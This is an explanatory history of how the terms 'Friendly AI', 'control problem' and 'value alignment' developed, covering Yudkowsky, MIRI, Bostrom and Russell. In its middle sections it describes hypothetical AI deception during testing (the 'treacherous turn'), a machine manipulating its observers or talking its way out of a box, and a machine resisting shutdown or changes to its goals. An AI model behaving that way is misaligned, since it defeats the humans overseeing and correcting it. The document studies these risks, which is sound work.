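# How "Friendly AI" and "Unfriendly AI" Gave Way to "AI Alignment"

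## What "Friendly AI" and "Unfriendly AI" meant, 2001 to 2012

"AI alignment" is the current name for the problem of making very capable AI turn out well for people. For roughly a decade before that name became common, the small community working on this problem often called it "Friendly AI", and called a powerful system that would not turn out well for people "Unfriendly AI". Both terms came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI theorist at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a non-profit that renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013.

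SIAI was concerned about superintelligence, meaning a system much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. The mathematician I. J. Good had argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so each one could build a smarter successor. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gave SIAI's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from it. Yudkowsky thought the explosion would probably be very fast, perhaps taking weeks or hours, which would leave people little time to notice a mistake in the first such machine. He used "Friendly AI" to mean getting that machine right beforehand.

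### The 2001 definition and its limits

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined Friendly AI as "the production of human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems that have advanced at least far enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. Its glossary listed three uses of the phrase: a field of study, an AI designed to be Friendly, and an AI that is currently Friendly. Yudkowsky used the term "failure of Friendliness" for cases where an AI designed to be Friendly does harm because of an error in its goals or false beliefs about the world.

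Yudkowsky used "Friendly" to mean "external behaviors that a human would roughly call 'friendly'". The word did not imply any particular internal design, such as a copy of the human instinct for friendship. He did not specify exactly which behaviours qualified, remarking that twenty futurists would give twenty answers. His own quick summary was the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion and stupidity, though he added that this would make sense to a fellow human and not to a young AI. He assumed for working purposes that a Friendly AI would not do things to people against their will and would try to fulfil their requests.

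The same document ruled out several obvious ways of producing good behaviour. No solution could depend on the AI having limited intelligence or believing false information, because such a solution might work well for a while and then fail completely as the AI improved. Yudkowsky also told designers to assume that nobody could constrain the AI by force. This was a planning assumption, "conservative" in the engineer's sense, like designing a bridge for more and heavier traffic than anyone expects. An AI that stays Friendly while controlling advanced nanotechnology can probably run a city's traffic lights safely, but running traffic lights safely is poor evidence that an AI would stay Friendly with more power. For the same reason, he told designers to assume that the first version must contain no unrecoverable error and that the programmers would make basic philosophical mistakes.

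With confinement and deception excluded, Friendliness depends almost entirely on what the AI is trying to do. Yudkowsky wrote that if the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you have already lost. He dismissed "restraining" or "controlling" AIs as an adversarial attitude carried over from conflicts between people. Although he defined "Friendly" by outward behaviour, his programme was mostly about motivation. This helps to explain the later complaint that the word suggested only value loading, the task of getting the right goals into a machine.

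That complaint fits the 2001 programme only loosely, since Yudkowsky did not think the main difficulty was choosing values. He divided the work into content (making a given decision correctly), acquisition (being able to learn what is Friendly) and structure (wanting to learn it), and held that only structure was unique to Friendly AI. His main way to achieve it was to have the AI treat its current goals as uncertain hypotheses about what Friendliness is. A programmer's statement about Friendliness then counts as evidence, much as a sensor reading does about the weather. Such an AI has a reason to accept correction, because its current goals may be wrong and defending them blindly could defeat the Friendliness they are supposed to approximate.

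Yudkowsky was fairly hopeful about Friendly AI in 2001. He called the possible harm from failure arbitrarily large, yet he expected even a hurried project to spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalled a period when he had acknowledged Friendly AI as "a consideration" without emotionally believing that failure was possible. He wrote this years later, but his 2001 estimate of programmer-hours is consistent with it.

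### Why "Unfriendly" did not mean hostile

An AI did not have to be malicious to count as Unfriendly. In 2001 Yudkowsky discussed an AI whose makers ask it to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, then an open problem about prime numbers. It converts the whole solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process. The AI need not dislike anyone, since the deaths are a side effect of gathering resources for the task.

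The example people remembered was the paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only goal is to bring about as many paperclips as possible. A sufficiently capable one would look for matter to turn into paperclips, including human bodies. Yudkowsky put the argument most briefly in a later exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan. As Caplan (2016) reproduced it, the maximiser "doesn't hate you but you're made out of atoms" that it can use, so leaving you alive would mean fewer paperclips.

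The argument rests on two claims. The first is that high intelligence can serve almost any goal, so a very clever machine need not be kind. The second is that some means, such as acquiring resources, are useful for very different goals. Caplan granted that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of the first claim too full of jargon to judge. Granting that much means rejecting the assumption that an AI will be safe as long as nobody makes it hateful. It does not show that anyone will build a machine with a single unbounded goal and the power to pursue it, and neither does the paperclip example, which assumes both.

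### What a Friendly AI should aim at, and two ways to miss

Three years after the definition, Yudkowsky (2004) made the best-known proposal for the AI's goal. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* suggested that the AI should act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people we would like to be. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request but would not get him the diamond. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this kind of correction from one man's factual mistake to what humankind would want on reflection.

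"Coherent" refers to agreement between people's extrapolated wishes. Yudkowsky did not mean a majority vote, since a strong and settled preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60%. He wanted preventing an outcome to require less agreement than steering humanity towards a particular one. If human wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, he wanted the attempt to "fail visibly and safely". He left how to compute any of this as an unsolved problem.

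CEV was one answer to the question of what Friendliness is, but Yudkowsky compared arguing about that question to planning the victory party before winning the battle. He thought the hard part of Friendly AI was specifying any lasting goal that would not, by default, lead a self-improving system to wipe out the human species. An AI trained to make people smile, for instance, might end up with a goal it could satisfy by covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

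He returned to the smiley faces in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in an academic volume on global catastrophes. There he distinguished two ways in which well-meaning programmers could produce an AI that was not Friendly. In a philosophical failure, the programmers build what they meant to build, but they meant to build the wrong thing. His example was a programmer who writes communism, libertarianism or another favourite political system into an AI, believing that it will make people happy. If the belief is false, the AI cannot correct it, because the programmer has made the political system its goal and left out the happiness that the system was supposed to produce.

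In a technical failure, the code does not do what its programmers think it does. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story, which he warned might be apocryphal, about a neural network the US Army wanted for spotting camouflaged tanks. The network sorted the researchers' photographs perfectly but did no better than chance when the Pentagon tested it. All the tank pictures had been taken on cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. He applied the lesson to a 2001 proposal by the researcher Bill Hibbard, who wanted machines to learn to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and body language, and wanted the result built in as their basic emotional values. While such a machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it appears to work as intended. Once it is powerful, it can manufacture whatever its recogniser scores as a smile. It may well understand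 that nobody intended this, but that understanding will not change its behaviour unless its code makes the programmers' intentions matter.

Hibbard replied that the tank analogy did not apply to reinforcement learning in general, and that a 2004 design had replaced the one being criticised. In the newer design, people's expressions of agreement would train the system to recognise happiness. In a June 2006 email, Yudkowsky (2006) told Hibbard that other AI researchers had made similar mistakes, and that the chapter singled him out because he had published the remark it quoted. The revised design seems better than the original, though a machine that could fake smiles could perhaps fake agreement too.

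Both kinds of failure involve good intentions. In an August 2006 draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) identified the danger as a "mistaken belief that an AI will be friendly", held by people with no detailed idea of what would make it friendly.

### Trouble with the words

In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky explained that he capitalised "Friendly" to distinguish the technical sense from the everyday one. This worked less well for the opposite term. In autumn 2009, editors of the wiki at LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky founded, argued about how to capitalise it on the talk page of the article *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*. On 30 October Zack M. Davis proposed writing "unFriendly" throughout. Vladimir Nesov thought the "funny capitalization" a little too much and doubted that the matter was worth anyone's attention. An editor with the username Wedrifid disagreed strongly, arguing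 that writing plain "unfriendly" was the kind of error that could leave humanity extinct, because it invited readers to forget that the word covered any superintelligence below the Friendly standard, including smiley-face makers. Davis then asked Yudkowsky at a meetup and reported, from memory, that Yudkowsky favoured the capital F. Davis settled on "unFriendly", but a later rewrite of the article used "Unfriendly".

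Wedrifid had identified a real weakness. The most important distinction, between hostility and mere failure to meet a standard, depended on a capital letter that nobody can hear in speech. A 2014 version of Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* shows how easily this distinction was lost. It explained that "friendly" was a technical term for agents that are safe and useful, but a few paragraphs later it said that Yudkowsky wanted friendly AI to counter "hostile intelligences".

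LessWrong editors also warned readers that a Friendly AI need not be personable, compassionate, fun to spend time with, or even sentient. They disagreed about whether a good result was enough to make an AI Friendly. One editor asked whether an AI that flips a fair coin, destroying humanity on heads and solving a mathematical conjecture on tails, would be Friendly if the coin landed tails. Nesov answered that one judges a system by what one should expect of it beforehand. The first editor took this as agreement that "having a positive effect" was an inadequate definition.

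Nor did the two words divide the field between them. An early version of the wiki article had a simple rule, that any artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with broad abilities like a person's) that was not Friendly was Unfriendly. By 2014 editors had replaced the rule with a list of exceptions:

- systems too weak to count as superintelligences
- systems such as a question-answering "oracle", which might not push strongly towards good or bad outcomes, or might do so only according to how people used them
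- systems on their way to becoming Friendly but still dangerous, for which the editors offered the name "Proto-Friendly AI"

In *Friendly AI*, a later encyclopaedia-style entry, Yudkowsky likewise placed some things outside both categories, including a rock and a wish-granting "genie" that considers only short-term objectives. He added that "Friendly AI" had come to mildly suggest a machine that governs itself, because that was the scenario he had first pictured. The vocabulary suited a single superintelligence acting on its own judgement, but was of little use for describing weaker or more obedient machines.

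By about 2012, "Friendly AI" also had rival definitions. A LessWrong post, *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"*, collected several. SIAI's website described an AI whose actions are on the whole beneficial to humanity. The Oxford researchers Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had written of "AI systems designed to be of low risk", and Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of SIAI had written of an AI with "a stable, desirable utility function" (a utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes). Other writers, including the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, sometimes used "Friendly AI" to mean Yudkowsky's own designs, and contrasted their proposals with it. The post warned that people might slide between the broad and narrow meanings, and so treat the general agreement that AI should benefit humanity as an argument for Yudkowsky's approach. One commenter alleged that the term's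 purpose was to win agreement before anyone asked what it meant. The name did create a risk of confusion, because it is hard to oppose something called "Friendly", but nothing in the 2001 document suggests that this was intended.

Critics outside the community took Friendly AI to be mainly a claim about ethics. In *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in The New Atlantis, Adam Keiper and Ari N. Schulman accused Friendly AI theorists of near-total ignorance of two thousand years of moral philosophy and treated them as the latest people arguing over which ethical system is best. The charge is partly fair as a criticism of CEV, but it largely doesn't apply to the work on structure and acquisition. Yudkowsky had written in 2001 that the field did not consist of listing prohibitions for AIs to follow.

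The term still reached the mainstream of computer science. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig used it in the 2009 edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by far the dominant textbook in the field. MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013) put its readership at some 1,200 universities. Russell and Norvig gave three and a half pages to the possibility that success in AI might end the human race, and credited Yudkowsky with the view that designers should build in friendliness from the start while expecting their designs to be flawed and the machine to change. They agreed that a fixed utility function would not work, because a powerful AI built in 1800 with the morals of the day would now be fighting to restore slavery. But they glossed friendliness, in lower case, as "a desire not to harm humans". Yudkowsky had defined it by behaviour, without assuming any particular inner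 state, and had included benefit as well as the absence of harm. Students who learned the idea from the textbook therefore learned something close to the everyday meaning, which the capital F was meant to exclude.

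## A renamed institute and two rival names for the problem, 2013 to 2014

On 30 January 2013 the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence announced that it had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In December 2012 it had sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University, a separate organisation. MIRI said in the announcement that it had also agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing it with Singularity University.

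Market research then shaped the choice of a new name. Researchers told the institute that they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". They also said that the name should be very general, like those of the Santa Fe Institute or the Stanford AI Laboratory, because an organisation's activities can change. Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, gave supporters the same reasons in *March Newsletter*.

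The announcement does not use the phrase "Friendly AI," which had not been part of the old name either. Researchers who disliked partisan names might well have disliked "Friendly AI" too. Even if MIRI drew that conclusion in 2013, it used the term more over the following year than it had before.

### Friendly AI after the renaming

In April, MIRI (2013) announced that it would put less effort into public outreach and concentrate on "Friendly AI math research". It described a Friendly AI as "a stably self-improving AI with humane values", which is narrower than Yudkowsky's 2001 definition, which was based on outward behaviour. It thought the open problems in philosophy, such as how to extrapolate human values, were still too confusing to state clearly, but the mathematical ones could be stated precisely. One of these was how an AI that rewrites itself can verify that its successor is trustworthy.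 A theorem by the logician Martin Löb makes it hard for such a system to trust the proofs of a successor that reasons in the same way.

MIRI preferred mathematics partly because mathematicians could work on a clear problem whether or not they thought it socially important. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it.

MIRI's mission statement already described a Friendly AI without using the name. In MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), a June post that used "Friendly AI" throughout, Muehlhauser explained that the statement's wording was a compromise with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI itself creating a Friendly AI, and Muehlhauser was less sure that it should try. They settled on wording under which MIRI would "as necessary" build a smarter-than-human intelligence with "humane, stable goals". Muehlhauser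 also complained that he and his colleagues often spent the first hour of a conversation working out what the other person meant, though he did not single out "Friendly AI" as a cause. He credited Bostrom and the philosopher Nick Beckstead with creating a shared language for the subject.

Muehlhauser came closer to discussing the label in MIRI's *2013 in Review*, published in February 2014. He described MIRI's task as creating a new Friendly AI research institute and a new research field. MIRI had held five workshops for 35 researchers, and he felt that it had made about as much public progress on Friendly AI in 2013 as in all its earlier years. But he had also learned that much of this work "need not be labeled as FAI research". Many of the problems could be framed as ordinary problems in logic, philosophy or economics, sometimes with no mention of AI, which could make the research palatable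 to universities. He had also found earlier academic work related to every problem Yudkowsky had described.

Muehlhauser saw a drawback in this, because people who did not have Friendly AI in mind could "work all day" on something closely related that had no value for it. His remarks were about how to present individual problems, and he did not propose a new name for the field. But they show that by early 2014 MIRI's director thought the label was optional for some audiences.

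The term also appeared in the title of an article by Muehlhauser and Bostrom in *Think*, a philosophy journal for general readers, which MIRI announced in December 2013 in *New Paper* (2013). *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) argued that control of the future could pass to machines quite suddenly. If computing power kept growing while the software for general intelligence lagged behind, the first program to reach human level would find enough cheap hardware to run a vast number of copies. Muehlhauser and Bostrom wanted programmers to encode human "(or at least humane)" values in such machines beforehand, while leaving room for moral progress. They doubted that confinement would be enough, because it would set human intelligence against superhuman intelligence, and because a less careful team would probably soon build such a machine too.

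The article uses the phrase "Friendly AI" only once outside its title, in quotation marks. Even so, Bostrom put his name to the article in the same year he published a book that used a different name for the problem.

### Bostrom's control problem

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) defined the control problem as "the problem of how to control what the superintelligence would do". He thought people would probably get only one chance to solve it, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals would stop anyone from replacing it or changing its preferences.

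Bostrom dropped the word "singularity" because people had used it in many confused senses and it had picked up "techno-utopian connotations", but he kept some of the vocabulary of friendliness. In the preface he warns about "unfriendly superintelligence", with a small u, a few lines from the definition of the control problem, and a later box is titled "An AI that wants to be friendly".

Chapter 9, which sets out the control problem in detail, starts from what economists call the principal-agent problem. It arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose interests differ and who knows things the principal does not. John Danaher, who summarised much of the book in a series of posts in 2014, gave an everyday example in a piece for IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of new technology. Suppose you hire someone to find you a house. You want a house that suits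 you, but the agent mostly wants the fee and can lie about how many houses they looked at.

Bostrom saw two such problems in building a superintelligence. The first is between the project's sponsors and the engineers they hire, and is much like the problems that companies already manage with contracts and oversight. The second is between the engineers and the machine. Those methods may fail here, because the machine could be far cleverer than anyone supervising it. Readers disagreed about which of these problems the new name covered. Danaher reserved "the control problem" for the second, while *Superintelligence 13*, a guide for a LessWrong reading group, applied it to both.

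Bostrom thought it could go badly wrong to test a superintelligence by watching how it behaves before giving it any power. A machine with harmful goals might understand that its makers will trust it with more if it behaves well. It would then have a reason to behave well while it was weak and to stop once it was strong enough to resist them, a change Bostrom called a "treacherous turn". Engineers would see good behaviour during testing from both a safe machine and a patient, dangerous one, so they would learn little from it about which they had. This is worse than Yudkowsky's smile-seeking machine, which did not have to plan any deception.

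Studying the machine in isolation would not entirely solve this. Bostrom pointed out that an observer learns something from a system's power consumption, its memory use and the traces it leaves after a shutdown, and that the system could shape any of these to influence the observer. It might "malfunction" in whatever way made people most likely to switch it on again. Observation can therefore fail if a machine understands its situation very well and plans far ahead, though the argument doesn't establish how likely such a machine is.

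Bostrom divided the possible solutions into two groups. *Capability control* limits what the machine can do, and *motivation selection* shapes its goals. Both have to be in place before the machine becomes superintelligent.

Boxing is the simplest example of capability control. Engineers might keep the machine in a sealed room with no robotic arms and no internet connection, and let it communicate only by typing. They would also have to block radio waves, which it might produce by moving electrons around in its circuits. A sufficiently clever machine might still talk its human gatekeeper into letting it out. Restricting it to yes-or-no answers would make that harder, but would also make it less useful. Bostrom's other methods of capability control include running the machine on slow hardware and setting "tripwires", which shut it down if it does something suspicious, such as trying to use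 a fake internet port. He also considered monitoring its beliefs and plans for the first sign that it intends to deceive. He warned that this might not work for neural networks, whose workings can be opaque, and suggested that this might be a reason to avoid them. Neural networks nevertheless became the standard way to build advanced AI.

For motivation selection, the classic example is to write down rules for the machine to follow. In Danaher's *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), the test case is Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. People come to harm all the time, so a powerful machine that took the law literally might put everyone into an artificial coma. A more careful definition of "harm" would rule out the comas, but its authors could not foresee every other odd case. Bostrom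 described three alternatives:

- giving the machine modest aims, such as answering questions
- giving it a procedure for working out the right values, as in Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition
- starting with a mind that already has decent motives, such as a person's, and making it more intelligent

The line between the families is not always clear. In one of Bostrom's schemes, the machine wants only tokens, which are secret number sequences that its operators hand out while it cooperates. The first token gives it 99% of the satisfaction it could ever have, the second gives it 99% of what is left, and so on, so the machine would gain little from a long-term plot. If rebelling always carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token, and cooperating carries less than a 1% risk, the machine does better to cooperate. Bostrom classed this as capability control, but Danaher found the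 category confusing, since the scheme depends on what the machine wants. The scheme could also fail if the machine did not trust its operators to keep handing out tokens, or if the operators could not tell whether its work was really in their interest.

"The control problem" covers more than "Friendly AI" did. Nearly all of Yudkowsky's 2001 programme falls under motivation selection, since it did not rely on constraining the AI by force. Bostrom's term also covers boxes and tripwires, and MIRI later objected to the word "control". The disagreement in substance was smaller than the names suggest, because Bostrom saw stunting and tripwires mainly as temporary safeguards during development. The names also refer to different kinds of thing, since "Friendly AI" is a machine people hope to build and "the control problem" is a problem they have not yet solved.

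Some critics doubted that there was much of a problem. *Superintelligence 13* quoted the science writer Brian Clegg, who liked the book but thought Bostrom had paid too little attention to switching the AI off, if necessary by shutting down the power station. The technology writer Kevin Kelly expected engineers to reprogram any AI whose decisions people disliked, and could not see what an AI would gain from making itself unalterable. Bostrom had an answer to Kelly, which was that a machine that lets people change its goals will probably not achieve its current goals, so it has a reason to resist.

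The economist Robin Hanson objected for a different reason. He thought people trust their neighbours because they live under the same institutions, and that bringing AIs under those institutions mattered more than giving them the right values. Bostrom answered this general idea by arguing that legal and economic penalties work only while there is a balance of power, and cannot restrain an agent that is already decisively ahead. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how quickly one machine could gain such a lead. Clegg, Kelly and Hanson have a much stronger case if progress is gradual and many groups keep pace with each other.

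### Russell's value alignment problem

Stuart Russell, who had helped bring Friendly AI into the standard textbook, offered the other new name in November 2014, during a discussion on Edge, a website where scientists and writers debate large questions. Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, argued that the real harm came from a quasi-religious mythology around AI. If small killer drones became cheap, he wrote, it would matter little whether teenagers or an algorithm directed them, and society would have to deal with the drones either way. Edge's editor invited replies and mentioned Bostrom's book as one source of the renewed interest.

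Russell called his reply "Of Myths and Moonshine". The title refers to the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed hopes of atomic power as "moonshine" in September 1933, a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell worried about machines that were very good at making decisions, not about machines becoming conscious or evil. By a good decision he meant one that scores well on a utility function supplied by people. He warned that this function might not match human values, which are hard to pin down, and that a capable system would try to stay in existence and acquire resources, whatever its task.

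He then argued more generally that when a machine optimises an objective that includes only some of the variables affecting the outcome, it will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those, the result may be terrible. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

An invented example shows how this happens. A machine has 10 units to divide between two goods, x and y. Its makers tell it to maximise x, but people value x multiplied by y. The machine chooses x = 10 and y = 0, which is worth 10 × 0 = 0 to people, while an even split would have been worth 5 × 5 = 25. It leaves y at zero only because each unit of y would mean one less unit of x.

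In the same example, a more capable machine can do more damage with the same mistaken objective. If the machine starts from the even split and moves d units from y to x, the result is worth (5 + d) × (5 − d), or 25 − d². A machine that can move only one unit lowers the value from 25 to 24, and people may not notice anything wrong, while a machine that can move all five lowers it to zero.

The example depends on the shared budget. If y had its own budget, the machine would have no reason to touch it, so leaving something out of the objective is not always harmful. Russell's point about resources makes the shared budget more plausible, since a machine that can use almost anything for its task competes with people for those resources. The makers could also require at least 4 units of y, but only if they remembered to consider y. The machine would then choose 6 and 4, worth 24.

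Russell wanted AI researchers to change their goal from pure intelligence to intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". He called the task "the value alignment problem" and said it had to be solved even for fairly unintelligent machines that work among people. He considered it part of AI research, just as containment is part of nuclear fusion research. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had started from superintelligence, whereas Russell described a task for the whole field, including people who thought superintelligence was centuries away.

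Russell developed the idea in a longer answer to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). He wrote that being better at making decisions "is not the same as making better decisions". AI researchers had followed economists and statisticians in treating the utility function as supplied from outside. When a machine pursued a bad one brilliantly, they could blame the function. Russell thought a machine should be able to learn what is desirable as well as how the world works.

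In the answer, which Edge published in full, he suggested inverse reinforcement learning as one method. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine learns to score well on a given reward function. In the inverse version, it watches someone else act and infers what reward function would explain their behaviour. A domestic robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning learns that the owner values coffee at that time of day, but does not itself start to want coffee.

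Russell admitted that this would be hard, because people are inconsistent and weak-willed and their values differ from place to place. He also said that nobody yet understood the extent to which better decision-making might magnify small errors in alignment. But he was fairly optimistic, because there is an enormous record of what people do and how they feel about it, and because companies have good economic reasons to want household robots and self-driving cars that respect human values. He proposed making machines very uncertain about what people want, and averse to risk, so that they would ask at length before doing anything serious. This resembles Yudkowsky's 2001 idea that an AI should treat its goals as uncertain hypotheses, although Russell proposed that machines learn the values largely from observed behaviour.

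"Provably" is the weakest part of the proposal. A claim has to be stated exactly before anyone can prove it, and Russell himself said that human values were at best very difficult to pin down. Researchers might prove that a machine learns a person's preferences under certain assumptions about how that person behaves, but the proof would not show that the assumptions are true or what to do when people want incompatible things.

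### An earlier "value alignment"

Shapiro and Shachter had used the phrase before Russell, in a 2002 paper. *User-agent value alignment* considers a user who relies on a piece of technology with different values from their own. Like Bostrom twelve years later, Shapiro and Shachter treated this as a principal-agent problem. They added the complication that the user and the machine see the problem in different terms, because the machine can perceive and do only a few things. They identified conditions that the two must meet before the user can trust the machine, and gave a constructive proof that it is always possible to create those conditions.

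There is no good reason to think Russell took the phrase from Shapiro and Shachter, since both of his Edge pieces cited Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro but not them. He may not have needed a source, because people who write about delegation commonly talk about aligning interests. Danaher did so in August 2014 when he described companies paying their managers in shares. The 2002 paper was also about much weaker machines than the ones that worried Bostrom, and it is easier to believe that trust is always achievable when the agent has only a few possible actions.

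## The switch to "alignment" and the reasons given, 2014 to 2016

MIRI stopped calling its subject "Friendly AI" in the same autumn that Russell wrote about value alignment on Edge. Rob Bensinger, a longtime MIRI staff member, later dated the change from drafts of the institute's research agenda. By his account, MIRI was still using "Friendly AI" in the drafts on 23 October 2014 and had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. It had already used "aligned" in passing, in phrases such as "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers".

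The change did not appear in public immediately. In MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (18 November 2014), Muehlhauser answered several contributors to the Edge discussion. He wrote about "AGI safety research" and used neither "Friendly AI" nor "alignment". MIRI published the agenda on 23 December. Its announcement, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, quoted the definition of "aligned" but did not mention "Friendly AI" or explain why MIRI had chosen a different term. The explanations in circulation come from later accounts.

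### What "aligned" meant in the agenda

In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), the MIRI researchers Soares and Fallenstein called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". They saw three challenges in building one: making it pursue its goals reliably, working out how to specify beneficial goals, and making it cooperate with its programmers while they correct the inevitable mistakes in its first version.

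Soares and Fallenstein thought good test results would not be enough. They cited a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection, to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The algorithm instead turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. It could not have found this trick in a simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein therefore wanted a theoretical understanding of why a machine would behave well outside the tests. They called this understanding "necessary" in the text MIRI quoted on publication day, but softened the word to "important" in a revised version.

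They proposed six research topics:

- *Realistic world models*: how a machine can learn about a world that it is itself part of, and recognise in that world the things its goals refer to.
- *Decision theory*: how to define the best available action, given that the machine will never take most of the actions it considers.
- *Logical uncertainty*: how to reason well about the consequences of known facts when there is no time to work them all out.
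- *Vingean reflection*: how a machine can judge a successor smarter than itself, whose actions it cannot predict in detail (the name refers to the writer Vernor Vinge).
- *Error tolerance*: how to build a machine that lets people correct it or switch it off, a property they called corrigibility.
- *Value learning*: how a machine can learn from evidence what its operators want.

The first four topics belong to the challenge of reliability, and only the last is about finding the right values. Soares and Fallenstein showed why the right values are not enough with the example of a machine meant to produce as much diamond as possible. Its makers can define diamond exactly by its atomic structure, without studying human values. But the machine may come to describe the world in terms of quantum physics, and it then has to work out which patterns in that description count as carbon atoms. If it gets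 this wrong, it will pursue something other than diamond, although its makers specified the goal correctly.

A machine can also have a suitable goal and reason badly about how to achieve it. The agenda's example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs, each of which must cooperate or defect without affecting the other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each program scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a program that defects alone scores 5 and the other scores 0. A program that treats the other's choice as fixed will find that defecting always scores higher, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. It defects, its copy does the same, and each scores 1 when both could have scored 3. Giving the program better values would not fix this mistake, because the mistake comes from ignoring the fact that its copy will make the same choice.

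Yudkowsky and Russell shared the idea of a machine that is uncertain about the right values and learns them. In discussing error tolerance, Soares and Fallenstein pointed out that such a machine would still have a reason to resist changes to the framework that governs its learning, even if the framework was flawed. They had only a partial solution to a smaller puzzle, the "shutdown problem", which is how to give a machine preferences that make it shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it any reason to press the button itself or to stop anyone else from pressing it.

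Value learning was still essential. A machine told to cure cancer might kidnap people for experiments even if it understood that nobody wanted this. Similarly, people know that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, but they use contraceptives anyway. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the machine to learn its operators' preferences, but they left open whose interests the "human interests" in their title were. They added in a footnote that the relevant preferences might instead be those of all humans, or of all sapient creatures.

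MIRI's first major document on alignment already used the word in a narrow sense as well as the broad one it had defined. The revised version says that reliable, error-tolerant designs are only beneficial "if they are aligned with human interests", and then turns to value learning. In that sentence, alignment is what a machine still lacks once the reliability and error-tolerance problems have been solved.

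### Where the word came from

Bensinger recalled that Russell suggested the term to MIRI in 2014, before anyone was using it publicly. After a brief talk with Yudkowsky, Bensinger gave a longer account, in which Russell and MIRI were both looking for a replacement for "the Friendly AI problem" and Russell proposed "the alignment problem" in conversation. Soares, who had co-written the agenda, skimmed the longer account and said that it did not "quite line up with my recollections", though it was perhaps better than nothing. Bensinger did not report which details Soares remembered differently.

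The AI researcher known as davidad gave another history, in which Bensinger took the term from Russell's Edge essay and Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015. MIRI as an institution was using the word by December 2014, when it put "Aligning" in the title of its agenda. Whether Bensinger could have taken the term from Russell's essay depends on when the essay appeared.

Russell's *Of myths and moonshine* went online after Muehlhauser's post of 18 November 2014 and before the end of that month. An online bibliography dates it to 14 November, but that is the date of the Lanier essay that started the discussion. Russell referred to comments by Rodney Brooks and Nathan Myhrvold, and Edge listed him seventeenth of eighteen respondents, which suggests that he replied later. Stronger evidence comes from an undated update to Muehlhauser's post, which notes that Russell "has now added a nice reply". The month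 is known because someone who shared Russell's essay online described Lanier's as from "earlier this month".

This leaves very little time for the essay to have been the source. MIRI had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November, so Russell's reply would have had to appear, and MIRI to revise its agenda, within about two days. If the reply appeared after 20 November, davidad's explanation is wrong for the agenda, although the essay may still have helped to spread the phrase. The argument relies on Bensinger's dates for the drafts, but he seems to have checked the drafts for them, which makes them better evidence than his memory of a conversation.

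Someone who hosted Russell at an event asked him whether he had coined the name of the problem and reported that he said he had not. However, *AI alignment*, a page from the online encyclopaedia Arbital, credited him with coining "value alignment problem". Yudkowsky wrote many of Arbital's entries, and LessWrong now hosts its pages. *Value alignment problem*, a project page from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge, said only that Russell "has called this the value alignment problem".

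Russell's reported denial is compatible with Bensinger's story, because he could have recommended the phrase without inventing it. Shapiro and Shachter had used "value alignment" in 2002, and MIRI had been writing "aligned with" in its drafts. A private suggestion from Russell fits the dates better than the published essay does, but the only direct evidence for it is one participant's memory. Another commenter remembered Yudkowsky asking on Facebook for a good word for the field, which would at least confirm that MIRI was looking for one.

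### Why not "Friendly"?

Years later, Bensinger recalled two reasons for abandoning the old name. He wrote that MIRI had always intended "Friendly AI research" to cover the full technical problem of making powerful AI safe, but that the emphasis on friendliness "made it sound like the problem was purely about value loading". MIRI also wanted a more neutral term now that the field was becoming established.

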